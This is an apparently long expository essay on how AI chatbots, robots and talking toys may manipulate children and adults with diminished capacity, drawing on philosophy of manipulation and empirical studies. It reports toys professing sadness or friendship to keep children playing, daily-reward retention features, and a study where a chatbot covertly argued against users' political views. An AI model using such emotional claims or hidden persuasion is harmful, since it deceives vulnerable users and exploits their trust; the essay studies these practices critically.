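# Manipulation by AI systems of children and other people with immature or diminished autonomy

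## Manipulation and immature autonomy: the problem

Manipulation is influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion and that people usually find objectionable. Philosophers have mostly studied it as something one capable adult does to another. But chatbots, talking toys and social robots also address children, adolescents, and adults who are less able to decide for themselves because of illness, injury or disability. Their autonomy (the ability to govern themselves by their own reasons and stable values) is still forming or has weakened. Most definitions of manipulation describe some interference with a person's reasoning, so they are awkward to apply to someone whose ability to reason is only partly present.

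Suppose a ten-year-old has been making up an adventure story with a chatbot and types "I have to go to bed". The chatbot could just wish the child good night. It could add a true reason for going, such as that children who sleep too little find it harder to concentrate at school. It could reply that the hidden door in the story has just begun to open. Or it could write "I'll be lonely" or "your mum won't mind". None of these five replies forces the child to do anything, but any of them might affect when the child goes to sleep. A ten-year-old can follow an argument about sleep, though perhaps not as an adult would.

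### What manipulation is, and when it is wrong

Much ordinary influence lies between rational persuasion and coercion. Rational persuasion means offering reasons and leaving the other person to weigh them, while coercion means using force or a threat so serious that no reasonable person would resist it. Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised 2026) opens with ten examples of influence, including charm, guilt trips, nagging, exaggeration and the threat to sulk. People commonly call all of these manipulation, although they work in very different ways.

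Noggle separates two questions about manipulation. The identification question asks what makes an influence manipulative, and the evaluation question asks when and why manipulation is wrong. The two are easily confused because calling someone manipulative is normally a criticism. But an interrogator who plays on a terrorist's feelings to find a hidden bomb seems both to manipulate the terrorist and to act rightly. Many philosophers would say that the manipulation is pro tanto wrong, meaning wrong to some degree, but that the lives saved outweigh this. Others would say that manipulation in such a case is not wrong at all. On either view, showing that an influence is manipulative does not settle whether it is wrong overall. This matters a good deal with children, because even devoted parents use charm and exaggeration on them daily.

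There are four main ideas about what makes an influence manipulative. On the bypassing account, manipulation works without engaging the target's conscious or rational deliberation. On the trickery account, the manipulator induces a faulty belief, desire, emotion or pattern of attention. On the pressure account, the manipulator penalizes refusal or makes it uncomfortable, short of coercion. The fourth idea is that manipulation works by exploiting a vulnerability in the target, such as inexperience, loneliness or confusion. Few philosophers think that pressure covers every case, and some combine several of these ideas in one definition. Each idea picks out a different feature of the bedtime replies, so a reply that looks suspect on one account may look harmless on another.

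### Capacity and competence

Medicine and law describe people who cannot fully decide for themselves in terms of decisional capacity, the ability to understand, weigh and decide a particular matter. Jennifer Hawkins and Louis Charland, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity*, list four abilities that nearly all theorists include: to express a choice, to understand the relevant facts, to appreciate that those facts apply to oneself, and to reason with them. Appreciation is the least obvious of the four. They describe an elderly woman with gangrenous feet who could repeat back to her surgeons that they wanted to amputate and thought she might die otherwise. She had taken in the information but did not believe it applied to her, and she went on to talk about what she would do once her feet had healed.

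Capacity depends on the decision and can vary over time. Someone may be able to decide where to live but not whether to have surgery. A patient may be confused for some hours after taking a drug and clear-headed before the next dose, and a person with moderate dementia may manage less well in an unfamiliar room or among strangers. Under English law, a person can lack capacity even if the loss is partial or temporary, or if it comes and goes, according to the *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes*, the official commentary on the statute. The Act's powers mostly apply to people aged 16 and over.

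Legal competence is different from capacity, although writers often use the two words interchangeably and American and British usage differ. Here, competence means the standing to have one's own decision count in law. Although capacity comes in degrees, the law has to treat a person as either competent or not, because somebody must have the final say. A ten-year-old may fully understand a choice and still lack the legal standing to make it, while an adult normally keeps that standing until someone shows that they lack capacity.

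Both notions determine who decides, but leave open how others may influence the person who does not. Even after a finding of incapacity, a decision-maker under the 2005 Act must involve the person as far as possible and consider his or her wishes and feelings. Pediatricians similarly seek agreement, called assent, from children who cannot legally consent. Hawkins and Charland add that clinicians developed the notion of capacity largely without help from philosophical theories of autonomy, so it remains an open question whether a competent decision is an autonomous one. A person could pass every test of capacity and still be manipulated through guilt.

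### Two accounts of childhood

Two philosophers have argued that skill in reasoning cannot be all that children lack.

In *Special Agents*, a chapter in a 2002 collection on the moral status of children, Robert Noggle points out that many adolescents reason better than some adults, yet few people think this ends their parents' authority. He thinks the deeper difference between children and adults has to do with time. Adults usually have a fairly stable set of "core concerns", the values, attachments and projects that guide their choices. These mostly change in an orderly way, so adults can plan for a future self who will care about roughly the same things. A young child's concerns are disorganized and short-lived, and nobody can tell which will survive into adulthood. Noggle writes that the child's future self really is a stranger, whereas an imprudent adult only treats his future self as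 one. Adults also know that their tastes can change completely because they have been through it once, which children have not.

This is why, on his account, children need parents to supply what he calls "prudence by proxy". The parent represents the interests of the person the child will become, because the child cannot yet see those interests as her own. Since the parent does not know who that person will be either, the sensible policy is to keep options open and build skills and resources that are useful in almost any life. For example, a parent sets a bedtime because a child who stays up to watch the rest of a story will be tired at school the next day.

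Tamar Schapiro's *Childhood and Personhood* (2003) also starts with a bedtime example. A father asks his two-year-old daughter which pajamas she would like to wear, but he is ready to overrule her if she insists on a pair too thin for a cold night. If he did the same to his wife, she would rightly object that he was treating her like a child. Schapiro thinks the difference in treatment could be justified because a child's choices are not yet fully her own. A difference in the quality of decisions could never justify it, because adults are entitled to decide badly. The child produces her actions, in the sense that they come from her beliefs and desires, but she does not yet author them, because she has no settled standpoint from which to endorse some of her impulses and disown others.

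That leaves the child in a position that Schapiro described in an earlier article (1999). Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *What About Children?* summarizes the problem: children must decide how to shape themselves as agents before they have the capacities to decide. They resolve this partly through play, by acting as agents until they become agents. Inventing an adventure at bedtime, with a friend or a chatbot, is part of this process.

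Schapiro draws the line between child and adult more sharply than experience seems to support. In PLATO's *What Is a Child?*, a reader who has done philosophy with children objects that children are often clear and consistent about the principles on which they choose, and that many adults are still working out who they are. The objection counts against treating everyone under 18 as a single kind of person, but it is weaker against the claim that people have to develop self-government and that others can help or hinder them. Noggle would agree with that claim, and the two accounts complement each other. Noggle explains why it is hard to say what a child "really" wants, since the child may have no stable wants. Schapiro explains why the wants a child does have carry less authority than an adult's. On either account, part of what an influence can damage has yet to develop.

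Children's position also differs from that of adults with diminished capacity, though the law may treat both as unable to decide. Schapiro compares the child to a friend in a severe depression who sets out to quit a job she normally loves. The depressed friend is no longer herself. The child is not yet herself. For the friend there is a standard to go by, namely what she values when she is well, and she may well return to it. Her autonomy is impaired. A person with advanced dementia may have lost autonomy for good, and there the evidence consists of past values together with whatever the person still cares about. The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska, whose work Hawkins and Charland discuss, argues that many patients in the middle stage of Alzheimer's disease can still value things after they have lost the ability to make their own treatment decisions. With a child, whose autonomy has not yet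 formed, there is no earlier self to consult. (Some adults with lifelong intellectual disabilities do not fit any of these descriptions neatly.)

### The dilemma

The trouble for a theory of manipulation is now easy to state.

- If manipulation is damage to mature reasoning, then nobody can manipulate a small child, or hardly, because the child has no mature reasoning to damage.
- If manipulation is any non-rational influence, then lullabies, praise and most of upbringing are manipulation.

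Both results are hard to accept. People ordinarily think that children are easier to manipulate than adults and should be protected for that reason, so a definition on which people can be manipulated only as they become harder to fool must be mistaken. And if "manipulation" covers both a lullaby and a confidence trick, the word is little help to a toy company deciding what it should not build.

The narrow definition seems to have trouble with young children as well as babies. Schapiro notes that an infant has no will to oppose, so there is no real difference between offering the infant help and imposing it, while a two-year-old can make it very plain that she does not want to go to bed. From then on, a manipulator has something to work on. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents his theory, Massimo Renzo holds that manipulators exploit a person's capacity to act for reasons rather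 than bypass it, and a capacity can be exploited before it is mature. This is probably the best way to ease the narrow side of the dilemma. But Renzo also describes manipulation as undermining people's efforts to respond adequately to their reasons, and it is unclear which reasons count as a child's: those she recognizes tonight, those she would recognize at twenty, or those her parents have for her.

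The broad definition causes trouble with adults too, because gruesome pictures of diseased lungs and a smart suit at a job interview both work by non-rational means, yet few people would call either manipulative. With adults, one could still insist on rational persuasion wherever it is possible, and some parents try to do this with children. Taking Children Seriously's *I know what’s good for you*, from a movement that opposes rules and boundaries, recommends telling children one's best theories and persuading them by reason, without coercion, manipulation or pressure. This policy is demanding but intelligible for a ten-year-old, and impossible for a baby. Noggle's chapter explains why it also has limits later on. A reason can move only someone who already values something, and a child has to get her first values from other people before she can choose among values for herself. Some non-rational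 influence is therefore a precondition of autonomy, and if all such influence were wrong, the way people become able to reason would be wrong too.

A similar problem arises for the evaluation question. Many philosophers say that manipulation is wrong because the manipulator takes over a choice that belongs to someone else. If a child's choices are not yet her own, the manipulator seems to take nothing from her. Schapiro's argument does not support this conclusion. She holds that adults earn their authority over children only by protecting their interests, promoting their capacity to govern themselves, and presenting rules, as far as possible, as principles the child could one day adopt. This does not permit a stranger, or a company with a product to sell, to interfere at will with choices a child cannot defend. If anything, the duties owed to a child are heavier, since she cannot hold anyone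 to them.

Others have tried to distinguish good upbringing from bad by how the adult behaves. Hohl argues that parents may shape their children's values if they encourage reflection, argue truthfully, respect other views, and avoid using their children as mere tools or threatening them with sanctions. Most of these conditions concern the conduct of the person exerting influence, so they do not assume that the person being influenced is a fully formed reasoner. However, Hohl wrote them for parents, who have a standing in the child's life that a chatbot lacks.

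The opposite risk is seeing manipulation everywhere. *Beasts, victims or competent agents* (Warming, Galløe and colleagues, 2019) examined public debates in Denmark and 41 research articles on manipulation, 20 of them about children and young people. It found that talk of manipulation portrays children as either helpless victims or scheming manipulators, and that adults can use either portrayal to discount what children say. In custody disputes, for instance, one side dismisses a child's wish not to see a parent as the other parent's doing. Because the paper studies how adults talk, it cannot show how often such dismissals are mistaken. Still, a theory that protected children from manipulation by ignoring their stated wishes would give up too much, and the same is true for adults with dementia or a learning disability.

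The cases below range from robots talking to preschoolers to a hospital chatbot and an eleven-year-old facing surgery. They differ in four ways. The first is the means of influence, such as a true reason, a false claim, a picture or a show of sadness. The second is what the person could notice or resist, which depends on age, condition and, for many adults, the time of day. The third is who gained. Manipulation can benefit its target, so who gains doesn't determine whether an influence is manipulative, but an influence that keeps a child talking for a company's sake needs more justification than one that gets the child to sleep. The fourth is the effect on developing abilities, such as whether a child gets practice in ending a conversation when she has decided to. Theories made for adults seldom consider this effect because they assume people already have those abilities.

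## Young children, robots and advertising: influence that bypasses reason

In the early 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked college students which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The answer was obvious, but everyone else in the room was working for Asch, and on two rounds in three they all named the same wrong line. The students went along with them on about a third of those rounds. *Children conform, adults resist* (Vollmer, Read and colleagues, 2018) repeated the experiment with robots in place of Asch's helpers.

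The experiment used three Naos, humanoid robots 58 centimeters tall. The robots followed a script: each turned to the screen, waited about a second, spoke its answer and sometimes looked at the participant. In 12 of the 18 rounds, all three gave the same wrong answer. Sixty adults took the test, 20 alone, 20 with three human helpers and 20 with the three robots. The human group made participants less accurate, as in Asch's experiments, but the robots had no detectable effect.

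Forty-three children aged seven to nine, from a primary school in the Plymouth area of England, took the test either alone or with the robots. Those with the robots made more mistakes than those alone, but only on the rounds where the robots were wrong. Of these mistakes, 74% matched the robots' answer. Two of the three lines were always wrong, so a child picking a wrong line at random would have matched the robots about half the time. Vollmer told the science journalist Bruce Bower that children may see a robot as a social character where adults see a machine.

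The samples were small, and no children took the test alongside other children, so nobody knows whether the robots swayed them more or less than classmates would have. The adults may also have resisted because the robots were so small. But the general pattern has held up fairly well. *Persuasion, pride and prejudice* (González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi, 2026) summarizes later research as showing that children under ten tend to conform to robots, while adults have resisted in many studies but not all.

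### Literal and broad bypassing

A child who repeats a robot's mistake may fit the bypassing account of manipulation, depending on what it means to bypass someone's deliberation. Philosophers usually test a definition by asking whether it sorts imagined cases correctly. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, warn that the intuitions behind this method may belong to a narrow group of Western philosophers. The imagined people are also mostly adults, so a definition can pass the usual tests and still give odd results for young children.

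Taken literally, an influence bypasses reason if it produces behavior with no input from deliberation, as hypnosis, conditioning or a subliminal message to drink Coke is supposed to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that popular accounts wildly exaggerate how well such techniques work, and that the definition is too narrow. Nagging and guilt trips leave the target free to think about whether to give in, yet they are standard examples of manipulation. For small children, the literal definition is also too broad. Parents who follow the same bedtime routine every evening are conditioning a toddler to feel sleepy, and hardly anyone would call that manipulative. The children in Plymouth heard the robots, looked at the lines and picked an answer, so nothing literally bypassed their deliberation.

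The broad version counts any non-rational influence on someone's deliberation as manipulation. This includes nagging and guilt trips, but also too many harmless influences. Appeals to the Golden Rule are a standard counterexample. "How would you feel if he took yours?" works on a child's imagination and feelings at least as much as on her reasoning, and such appeals are one of the main ways children learn to consider other people. A defender of the broad version could reply that some appeals to emotion are rational. That is probably true, but the defender would then need to explain which ones, which is close to the original question.

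The same difficulty comes up with beliefs. Nobody can check everything they hear, and a seven-year-old learned most of what she knows about the world beyond her street from what other people told her. If relying on someone's word counts as non-rational, then nearly all teaching bypasses reason. But if it counts as rational, a child who defers to a robot may be reasoning quite well.

### Deference to robots and chatbots

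A child might name the robots' line because she wants to fit in, which psychologists call normative influence, or because she takes the robots' answers as evidence, which they call informational influence. Asch made the right answer obvious so that only the wish to fit in could explain a mistake. It is less clear that this works with children, because the experimenter in Plymouth told them that they were taking an "eye test". That may have given them some reason to doubt their eyesight. Vollmer and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how well the participants thought the robots could see.

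Neither explanation implies that the child's reason was bypassed. She may be weighing testimony against what she sees, or she may know the right answer but not want to stand out, which is closer to pressure. Because the children answered aloud, we can't tell from the experiment which explanation is right. Asch found that people conformed less when they wrote their answers in private, and private answers would have helped separate the two explanations here. What children say in front of others can be a poor guide to what they think or do. *Who will you imitate?* describes a school imitation game in which children reported copying a Nao robot's odd movements more than the video showed, perhaps because they thought the adults wanted that answer.

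Other studies suggest that children are choosy about whom they believe. In *Children Selectively Trust Informative Gestures from Non-Agentic Robots*, Goldman, Poulin-Dubois and Baumann (2026) found that five-year-olds sided with a robot that had been accurate. Three-year-olds also noticed accuracy but hesitated to prefer a competent robot to an incompetent human. *Robots versus humans*, from Asia Research News, describes a study by researchers in Singapore in which children aged three to five also took past accuracy into account, and the younger ones favored an inaccurate human over an equally inaccurate robot.

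Older children also distinguish between topics. In *Children's Trust in AI Chatbots*, Murugavel and Girouard asked 125 children aged 7 to 14 whom they would rather ask about their own health. The children picked a doctor over a chatbot 98% of the time, but a grown-up over a chatbot only 60% of the time. *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026) reviews earlier work and finds that children judge voice assistants mainly by competence and predictability, and that their trust shifts most when they learn where an assistant gets its information, all of which are sensible grounds for trust.

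The most worrying recent result comes from Haber, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Children Evaluate Scientific Explanations Provided by Digital Voice Assistants*. They asked 310 American children aged four to six whether they would ask a voice assistant such as Alexa or a person about rain, airplanes or fish. The person was "a child like you" for some children and a teacher at their school for others. The children then heard an explanation from each, one informative (for instance, fish take in water through their gills and get oxygen from it) and the other circular (fish breathe under the water and do not live on land). Most children preferred the assistant, whether the alternative was another child or a teacher. They also tended to rate the assistant's explanations as good even when these were circular, whereas ratings of a teacher's circular explanations were no better than evenly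 split.

The comparison slightly favored the assistant, because each child heard from the assistant they knew best, while the teacher was a picture of a generic person. More children mostly sided with the assistant when its explanations were better than the teacher's, so quality had some effect. Still, the children who did so seem to have checked the assistant's answers less closely than a teacher's. This is arguably reasonable, since a five-year-old cannot judge an explanation of gills, and a speaker that has usually been right about the weather is probably right about fish. But it also lets whoever controls the speaker get a bad answer accepted because earlier ones were good.

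This weakness does not disappear with age. González-Oliveras and colleagues had 22 secondary school students work through a geometry problem with a robot that defended a wrong solution to the last part. All of the students had already produced evidence for the right solution. Three accepted the robot's version at once, eleven more accepted it after a debate, and eight held out. The students argued back, so the robot can hardly be said to have bypassed their deliberation. Its arguments were bad, but the students could not see why.

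A robot's manner can also affect whether students agree with it. For *Sense and Sensibility* (2025), the same team, González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi, had 40 Swedish high-school students answer true-or-false questions about electric circuits. The students agreed with the robot 94% of the time when it sounded and looked certain, and 71% of the time when it seemed unsure. The robot was right on all of these questions, so the comparison doesn't show whether a confident manner makes students accept mistakes. On two other questions, where the robot was wrong, students with more experience of language models were more likely to follow it.

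Is an air of certainty a non-rational influence? In a human expert it is often evidence, because people who know a subject tend to sound sure and to hesitate where they are not. Here the researchers had set the robot's face and voice independently of how reliable it was, which made the cue worthless without making the students foolish for using it. This seems the right thing to say about much of children's deference to machines. The child's reliance is reasonable as far as it goes, and the fault, where there is one, lies with whoever gives the machine signs of competence it has not earned. If so, the bypassing account looks for the fault in the wrong place. (Signs of a mind have effects too. Telling children that a robot can think or feel changes how much they want to befriend it and learn from it, as *The Minds That Matter* reports, and toys that claim to have feelings raise this problem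 in a sharper form.)

### Hidden from whom?

A third version of the account is more promising for children. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target is not aware of and could not easily notice, even by trying to work out what was affecting the decision. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, rejects this view but explains that it is attractive because people who are being persuaded or coerced generally know what is happening to them, so hiddenness would distinguish manipulation from both.

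A guilt trip is usually obvious to its target but still manipulative, which makes it the standard counterexample to the view that manipulation must be hidden. An influence can also go unnoticed without being manipulative, as Klenk shows with a nurse who assists at your operation without your paying attention to her. Some philosophers reply that manipulators hide their intentions, though they may leave the influence itself in the open. Radim Belohrad, for example, holds that manipulators always project intentions other than their real ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample to this reply, a teenager who nags for a new phone and whose intention is obvious.

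The robot experiment fits the idea of hidden intention rather well. The children could hear the robots clearly, but they thought they were having their eyes tested, and the experimenter explained only afterward that the robots had been trying to "trick" them. On Belohrad's view, the researchers, not the robots, manipulated these children. The researchers had the consent of the parents and the school, and most people would think the deception justified.

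Both ideas overlook that whether an influence is hidden depends on who is being influenced. Suppose a cartoon tiger on television tells viewers that a breakfast cereal is delicious. An adult sees at once that a company has paid for this to sell cereal, but a four-year-old may just see a tiger who likes cereal. The company has concealed nothing, and it could print "advertisement" across the screen without changing what the child sees.

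Psychologists have studied children's understanding of advertising since the 1970s. A task force of the American Psychological Association reviewed the research in 2004 and concluded that children below the age of about four or five do not consistently tell commercials from programs, and that most children below about seven or eight do not recognize that commercials are meant to persuade them. Thomas Robertson and John Rossiter found in 1974 that only about half of the first-grade boys they interviewed understood this persuasive purpose, compared with nearly all of the fifth-graders. The ages depend partly on how children are tested, since they can often point to a right answer before they can explain it.

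In 1978, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission drew on such findings to propose a ban on all television advertising aimed at audiences with a significant share of children under eight, whom they considered too young to understand that advertising is meant to sell. They also proposed restrictions on advertising sugary foods to older children. Broadcasters, advertisers and food companies fought the plan, and the *Washington Post* accused the Commission of acting as a national nanny. In 1980 Congress took away the Commission's power to restrict children's advertising as unfair, and the Commission closed the proceeding in 1981.

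The staff's final report concluded that children of six and under trust advertising indiscriminately and do not understand its persuasive bias. The only effective remedy would be a ban on advertising aimed at them, but the staff thought this unworkable because young children watched much of their television alongside older viewers. This objection has less force against a chatbot or a talking toy, which speaks to one child at a time and may well have information about her age. But a recommendation in the middle of a conversation is not set apart, as a television commercial is, by a break between programs and its own music. Vollmer and colleagues wondered whether people would comply more readily with a robot that recommends products than with ordinary advertising.

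On the hidden-influence account, whether a child has been manipulated depends on who should be able to notice the influence. If an influence is hidden whenever the child could not easily notice it, then almost everything adults do to guide small children is hidden, including using a cheerful voice to announce bath time. If it is hidden only when an ordinary adult could not easily notice it, then the cereal company's tiger is not hidden and the company has manipulated no one. The account therefore faces the familiar problem with children of counting either too much as manipulation or too little.

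The best test is probably whether the influence depends on the child's not understanding it. The philosopher Alan Strudler suggested something like this for adults, arguing that it is enough for manipulation that a chain of events has its effect only because the person is unaware of the chain. A lullaby passes this test, because a child who knows that her father is singing to get her to sleep still gets sleepy. The tiger fails it at least in part, since Robertson and Rossiter found that children who understood the purpose of commercials trusted them less and wanted the products less. A toymaker can apply the test without deciding how rational a four-year-old is, by asking whether the product would still influence a child who had just had it explained to her.

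The test counts some harmless things as manipulation, such as hiding grated carrot in a pasta sauce, which works only as long as the child does not find out. This is easy to justify because the parent is looking after the child and would have little to be ashamed of if the child found out. A company that relies on a child's ignorance to sell her something has a much weaker excuse.

### Covert persuasion in adults

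A large experiment suggests that hidden influence is not especially powerful for adults and politics, although much of the worry about it assumes that it is. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters in three American states to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, some got a version with secret instructions to argue against the user's position on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. Another group used the normal chatbot for the same eight weeks and then had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds.

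The open conversation moved opinion by roughly half a point on a five-point scale, about ten times as much as eight weeks of covert argument. The researchers estimate that if the policy had been on a ballot, the open conversation would have shifted the vote by 21 percentage points and the covert argument by 1 point, a figure they could not statistically distinguish from zero.

One reason was that people seldom talk to a chatbot about basic income. Even after the researchers added economic news and conversation starters to encourage the topic, 40% of the covert group never encountered it. But those who did shifted their views only a little more. A passing remark in a chat about household budgets persuades less than a sustained argument. The covert group was also slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and less inclined to keep using it.

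This is good evidence that secrecy does not make a chatbot especially persuasive. It also gives reason to doubt that children will be safe once they can recognize persuasion. The adults in the open conversation knew that the chatbot was trying to change their minds, and it changed them anyway. Teaching an eight-year-old to spot an advertisement may be worthwhile, but we should not expect too much of it.

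The small effect of the covert chatbot is harder to generalize to children, because Velez and colleagues studied adults who already had views on a policy that rarely comes up. A chatbot meant to make a child want a toy, or want to keep playing, has more opportunities to persuade, because the child talks about toys and play all the time. An adult who senses bias can also switch to a competitor, whereas a five-year-old may not know that anyone is trying to persuade her and probably did not choose the product. On the other hand, a parent in the room may overhear, and young children's enthusiasms often pass quickly. How these factors balance out is an empirical question that a study of voters cannot settle.

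The result is also hard to apply to young children. The experiment compares covert with open persuasion, and the open conversation was open because participants could recognize it as an attempt to persuade them, which many children under seven or eight could not do. If a chatbot spent ten minutes telling a five-year-old why she needs a particular doll, an adult would recognize a sales pitch, but the child would think she was chatting about dolls. The persuasion would be as hidden from her as in the covert condition and as sustained as in the open one, so nobody should assume that its effect would be closer to the smaller of the two numbers.

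## Talking toys that claim to have feelings: influence by trickery

A toy can also influence a child by telling her something false. Suppose a robot says it will be sad if she leaves, and she stays to spare its feelings. Staying is a kind and sensible response to what she believes, but the belief is faulty. On the trickery account, a manipulator induces a faulty belief, desire, emotion or pattern of attention, and the target's own reasoning then leads to the action. Several companies now sell bears, rockets and robots with a chatbot inside, and some of these toys talk as if they had feelings.

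### What the toys said

Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) bought four such toys for *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, a report by the American consumer group US PIRG Education Fund. Three worked well enough for a full test: Miko 3, a small robot on wheels with an animated face; Grok, a stuffed rocket from the company Curio (unrelated to the chatbot of the same name); and Kumma, a teddy bear from FoloToy. The fourth, Robot MINI, kept losing its internet connection. Curio markets Grok for children as young as three, and Miko 3 is meant for ages five to ten.

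The group's researchers talked to the toys, sometimes for up to an hour. They looked for unsuitable content, features that prolong play, weak privacy and missing parental controls. The toys often answered the same question differently at different times, so the quotations show what such a toy may say but not how often. They also don't show how a child would interpret it.

All four toys presented themselves as friends. Miko 3 came with a card addressed to "Dear best buddy". Kumma introduced itself as "your best AI friend" and Grok as "your cheeky rocket buddy". Robot MINI said only one line before it failed, about how glad it was to see its buddy.

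Claims about feelings came up mostly when a researcher mentioned leaving. Asked how it would feel, Miko 3 answered "I would feel very sad if you went away" and added "You mean a lot to me". Grok said "I love hanging out with you" to a researcher who wanted to turn it off. No published reply includes the words "I love you" or "I missed you", though some come close, and none asks a child for a secret. But Murray and colleagues worry that a child may confide secrets in a toy she takes for a trusted friend, without realizing that a company is behind it. Curio's app, for instance, gives parents a full transcript of what their child has said to Grok, and the company keeps it for 90 days.

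Other testers heard similar things. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) covered Miko 3 and two plush toys, Grem and Bondu, and rated the overall risk "Unacceptable". According to CapRadio's *Study warns AI toys pose unacceptable risks to young children* (2026), the toys agreed when testers called them a best friend, and replied with phrases like "I really look forward to our chats". In Education Week's *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026), Common Sense Media's head, Jim Steyer, speaks of "manipulative tendencies". Curio, which also makes Grem, responds in the same article that it puts parents' permission and control at the center. Even if it does, a parent's permission has no bearing on whether what the toy says is true.

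Toy makers have changed some things, but apparently not their toys' professions of friendship. After the PIRG report, OpenAI, whose model ran Kumma by default, suspended FoloToy, and FoloToy temporarily took the bear off sale. The National (2025) reported that FoloToy made changes after an internal safety audit. *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* lists changes concerning matches and sexual talk, but none concerning professions of friendship. PIRG tested seven toys for its 2026 report, and two of them again gave sexually explicit answers, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). Amazon, Walmart and Macy's then withdrew two of the tested toys, if toynews-online.biz's *Cute Companions or Hidden Hazards?* (2026) is right. Companies have acted on content that nearly everyone thinks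 unsuitable, but there is less agreement about whether a toy should tell a child that it is fond of her.

### How children treat the toys

Researchers at Cambridge filmed 14 young children playing with Gabbo, another Curio toy, at London children's centres. The University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* describes the children hugging and kissing the toy and saying they loved it. When one five-year-old said they loved Gabbo, it answered with a "friendly reminder" to keep to its guidelines. Emily Goodacre, one of the researchers, said that the children's affection might simply reflect vivid imaginations. An early-years practitioner feared that they would become attached to a toy "they think loves them back, but doesn't". This difference matters for the trickery account, because a child who only imagines that a toy loves them is not mistaken.

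Older children were more skeptical, though not consistently. In *Toys that listen, talk, and play*, Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) gave Curio's toys to eight children aged 6 to 11. One girl, Ivy, hugged a toy after it named its favorite number, and she wanted it to have a phone number so it could talk to the children at any time. Elias called his toy "fake". The researchers also asked the children to finish comic strips about toys that went wrong. In Sofia's strip, a toy demanded $4.99 to keep remembering her friends, and she haggled with it over the price. Dangol told the University of Washington that such toys "could manipulate the kids into attachment", but the study's two short sessions cannot show whether they do.

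Children also test a toy's affection. In *If My Toy Could Talk* (Xiao, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026), 76 children aged seven to nine designed talking versions of their own toys. In the conversations of 68 of them, 24 children tried to find out how the toy felt about them, either by asking questions like "Do you like me?" and "Do you trust me?" or by announcing "I don't like you". Such tests are a reasonable way to learn about a new classmate, but they work poorly on a chatbot because it can produce an affectionate answer whether or not it feels any affection.

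### Faulty beliefs, desires and emotions

Robert Noggle gave the trickery account its best-known form in 1996. He pictured a person's beliefs, desires and emotions as levers, each with an ideal setting. A manipulator deliberately moves a lever away from its ideal setting or keeps it from moving closer, as Werner (2024) explains in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*.

Beliefs should be true and relevant to the situation. "I missed you" plainly fails this standard, because missing someone requires at least remembering them. In its ordinary mode, Miko 3 kept nothing from one prompt to the next. When a PIRG researcher told it his favorite color and immediately asked what it was, the robot could not name it. A toy with a better memory could store the date of the last conversation, but that would not amount to missing the child. "I love you" is a little harder to judge, since philosophers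 disagree about whether a machine could have feelings at all. Still, a toy that would say the same to any child who switched it on does not love this child in particular.

Desires should fit what a person believes she has reason to do, and Noggle counts conditioning and weakness of will among the things that distort desires. If a child wants to go back to a robot because she thinks it has missed her, her desire fits her beliefs, and the fault is in the belief that it missed her. Miko 3's "daily bonus", which rewards a child with gems for every day she plays, comes closer to producing a faulty desire, because it may get her to switch the robot on when she no longer thinks it much fun. The norm barely applies to a three-year-old, since she is only starting to form beliefs about what she has reason to do.

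Emotions should suit the situation and draw attention to what matters most in it. Children have always loved their toys, and that affection is not a mistake just because a toy cannot return it. But a child who feels guilty about leaving a robot alone is responding to a harm that does not exist. "I missed you" is more likely than "I love you" to make her feel guilty, because it implies that her absence hurt somebody.

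Noggle's 1996 paper has no separate norm for attention, but its requirement of relevance suggests that people should attend to what bears on their decision. A child deciding whether to go out and play should think about her friends, and perhaps about whether she is tired. A robot's "I missed you" directs her attention to the robot, and would do so even if the claim were true. A toy can also misdirect attention without saying anything false. When a PIRG researcher told Miko 3 "I want to play with my friends", the toy started a nursery-rhyme video. Murray and colleagues could not tell whether the company had designed it to do so.

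The philosopher Anne Barnhill accepts the core of Noggle's account but adds that a manipulator makes someone fall short of these ideals in ways that are typically not in that person's interest. A father may tell his daughter that her lopsided drawing is the best horse he has ever seen, and a grandmother may tell a child "I missed you" after a week when she was too busy to. Noggle's original account seems to count both as manipulators, since each gives a child a false belief. Barnhill's probably does not, because encouragement and warmth are usually good for children.

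Whether a toymaker can use the same defense depends on how attachment to talking toys affects children, and nobody knows. Murray and colleagues point out that it is too early for long-term studies. Mitch Prinstein of the American Psychological Association told a Senate committee that the consequences of bots interfering with young children's bonds with caregivers are unknown but probably damaging.

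Noggle's later work on childhood offers a way to judge in the meantime. If what is good for a child is whatever would be useful in almost any life, that surely includes learning to get on with friends who can be bored, hurt or cross. The toys give her little practice at this. When children in Dangol and colleagues' study called the toys ugly or dumb, the toys stayed friendly and often apologized.

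### Whose standard decides?

Judging a belief or feeling faulty requires a standard, which could be the influencer's, the target's or an objective one. Noggle chose the influencer's. He doubted that there is an objective standard for how worried or angry someone should be, and he thought that if the target's ideals were the standard, influencers could never know whether they were manipulating. His choice also makes manipulation resemble lying, since liars say what they believe to be false.

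Werner objects to Noggle's account with the case of Egon, who is convinced that other people are in their ideal condition when they serve his interests. When Egon influences people for his own benefit, he never leads them away from his ideal for them, so on Noggle's account he never manipulates them. Just as oddly, if he weakens for a moment and tells someone a useful truth that does not serve him, he leads that person away from this ideal and so counts as a manipulator. Werner thinks Egon is an extreme case of a common bias, since most people's ideas about what is good for others are somewhat self-serving. The account is also little help to someone who wants to behave well, because it leaves unclear how far she should judge by her own values and how far by those of the person she is influencing.

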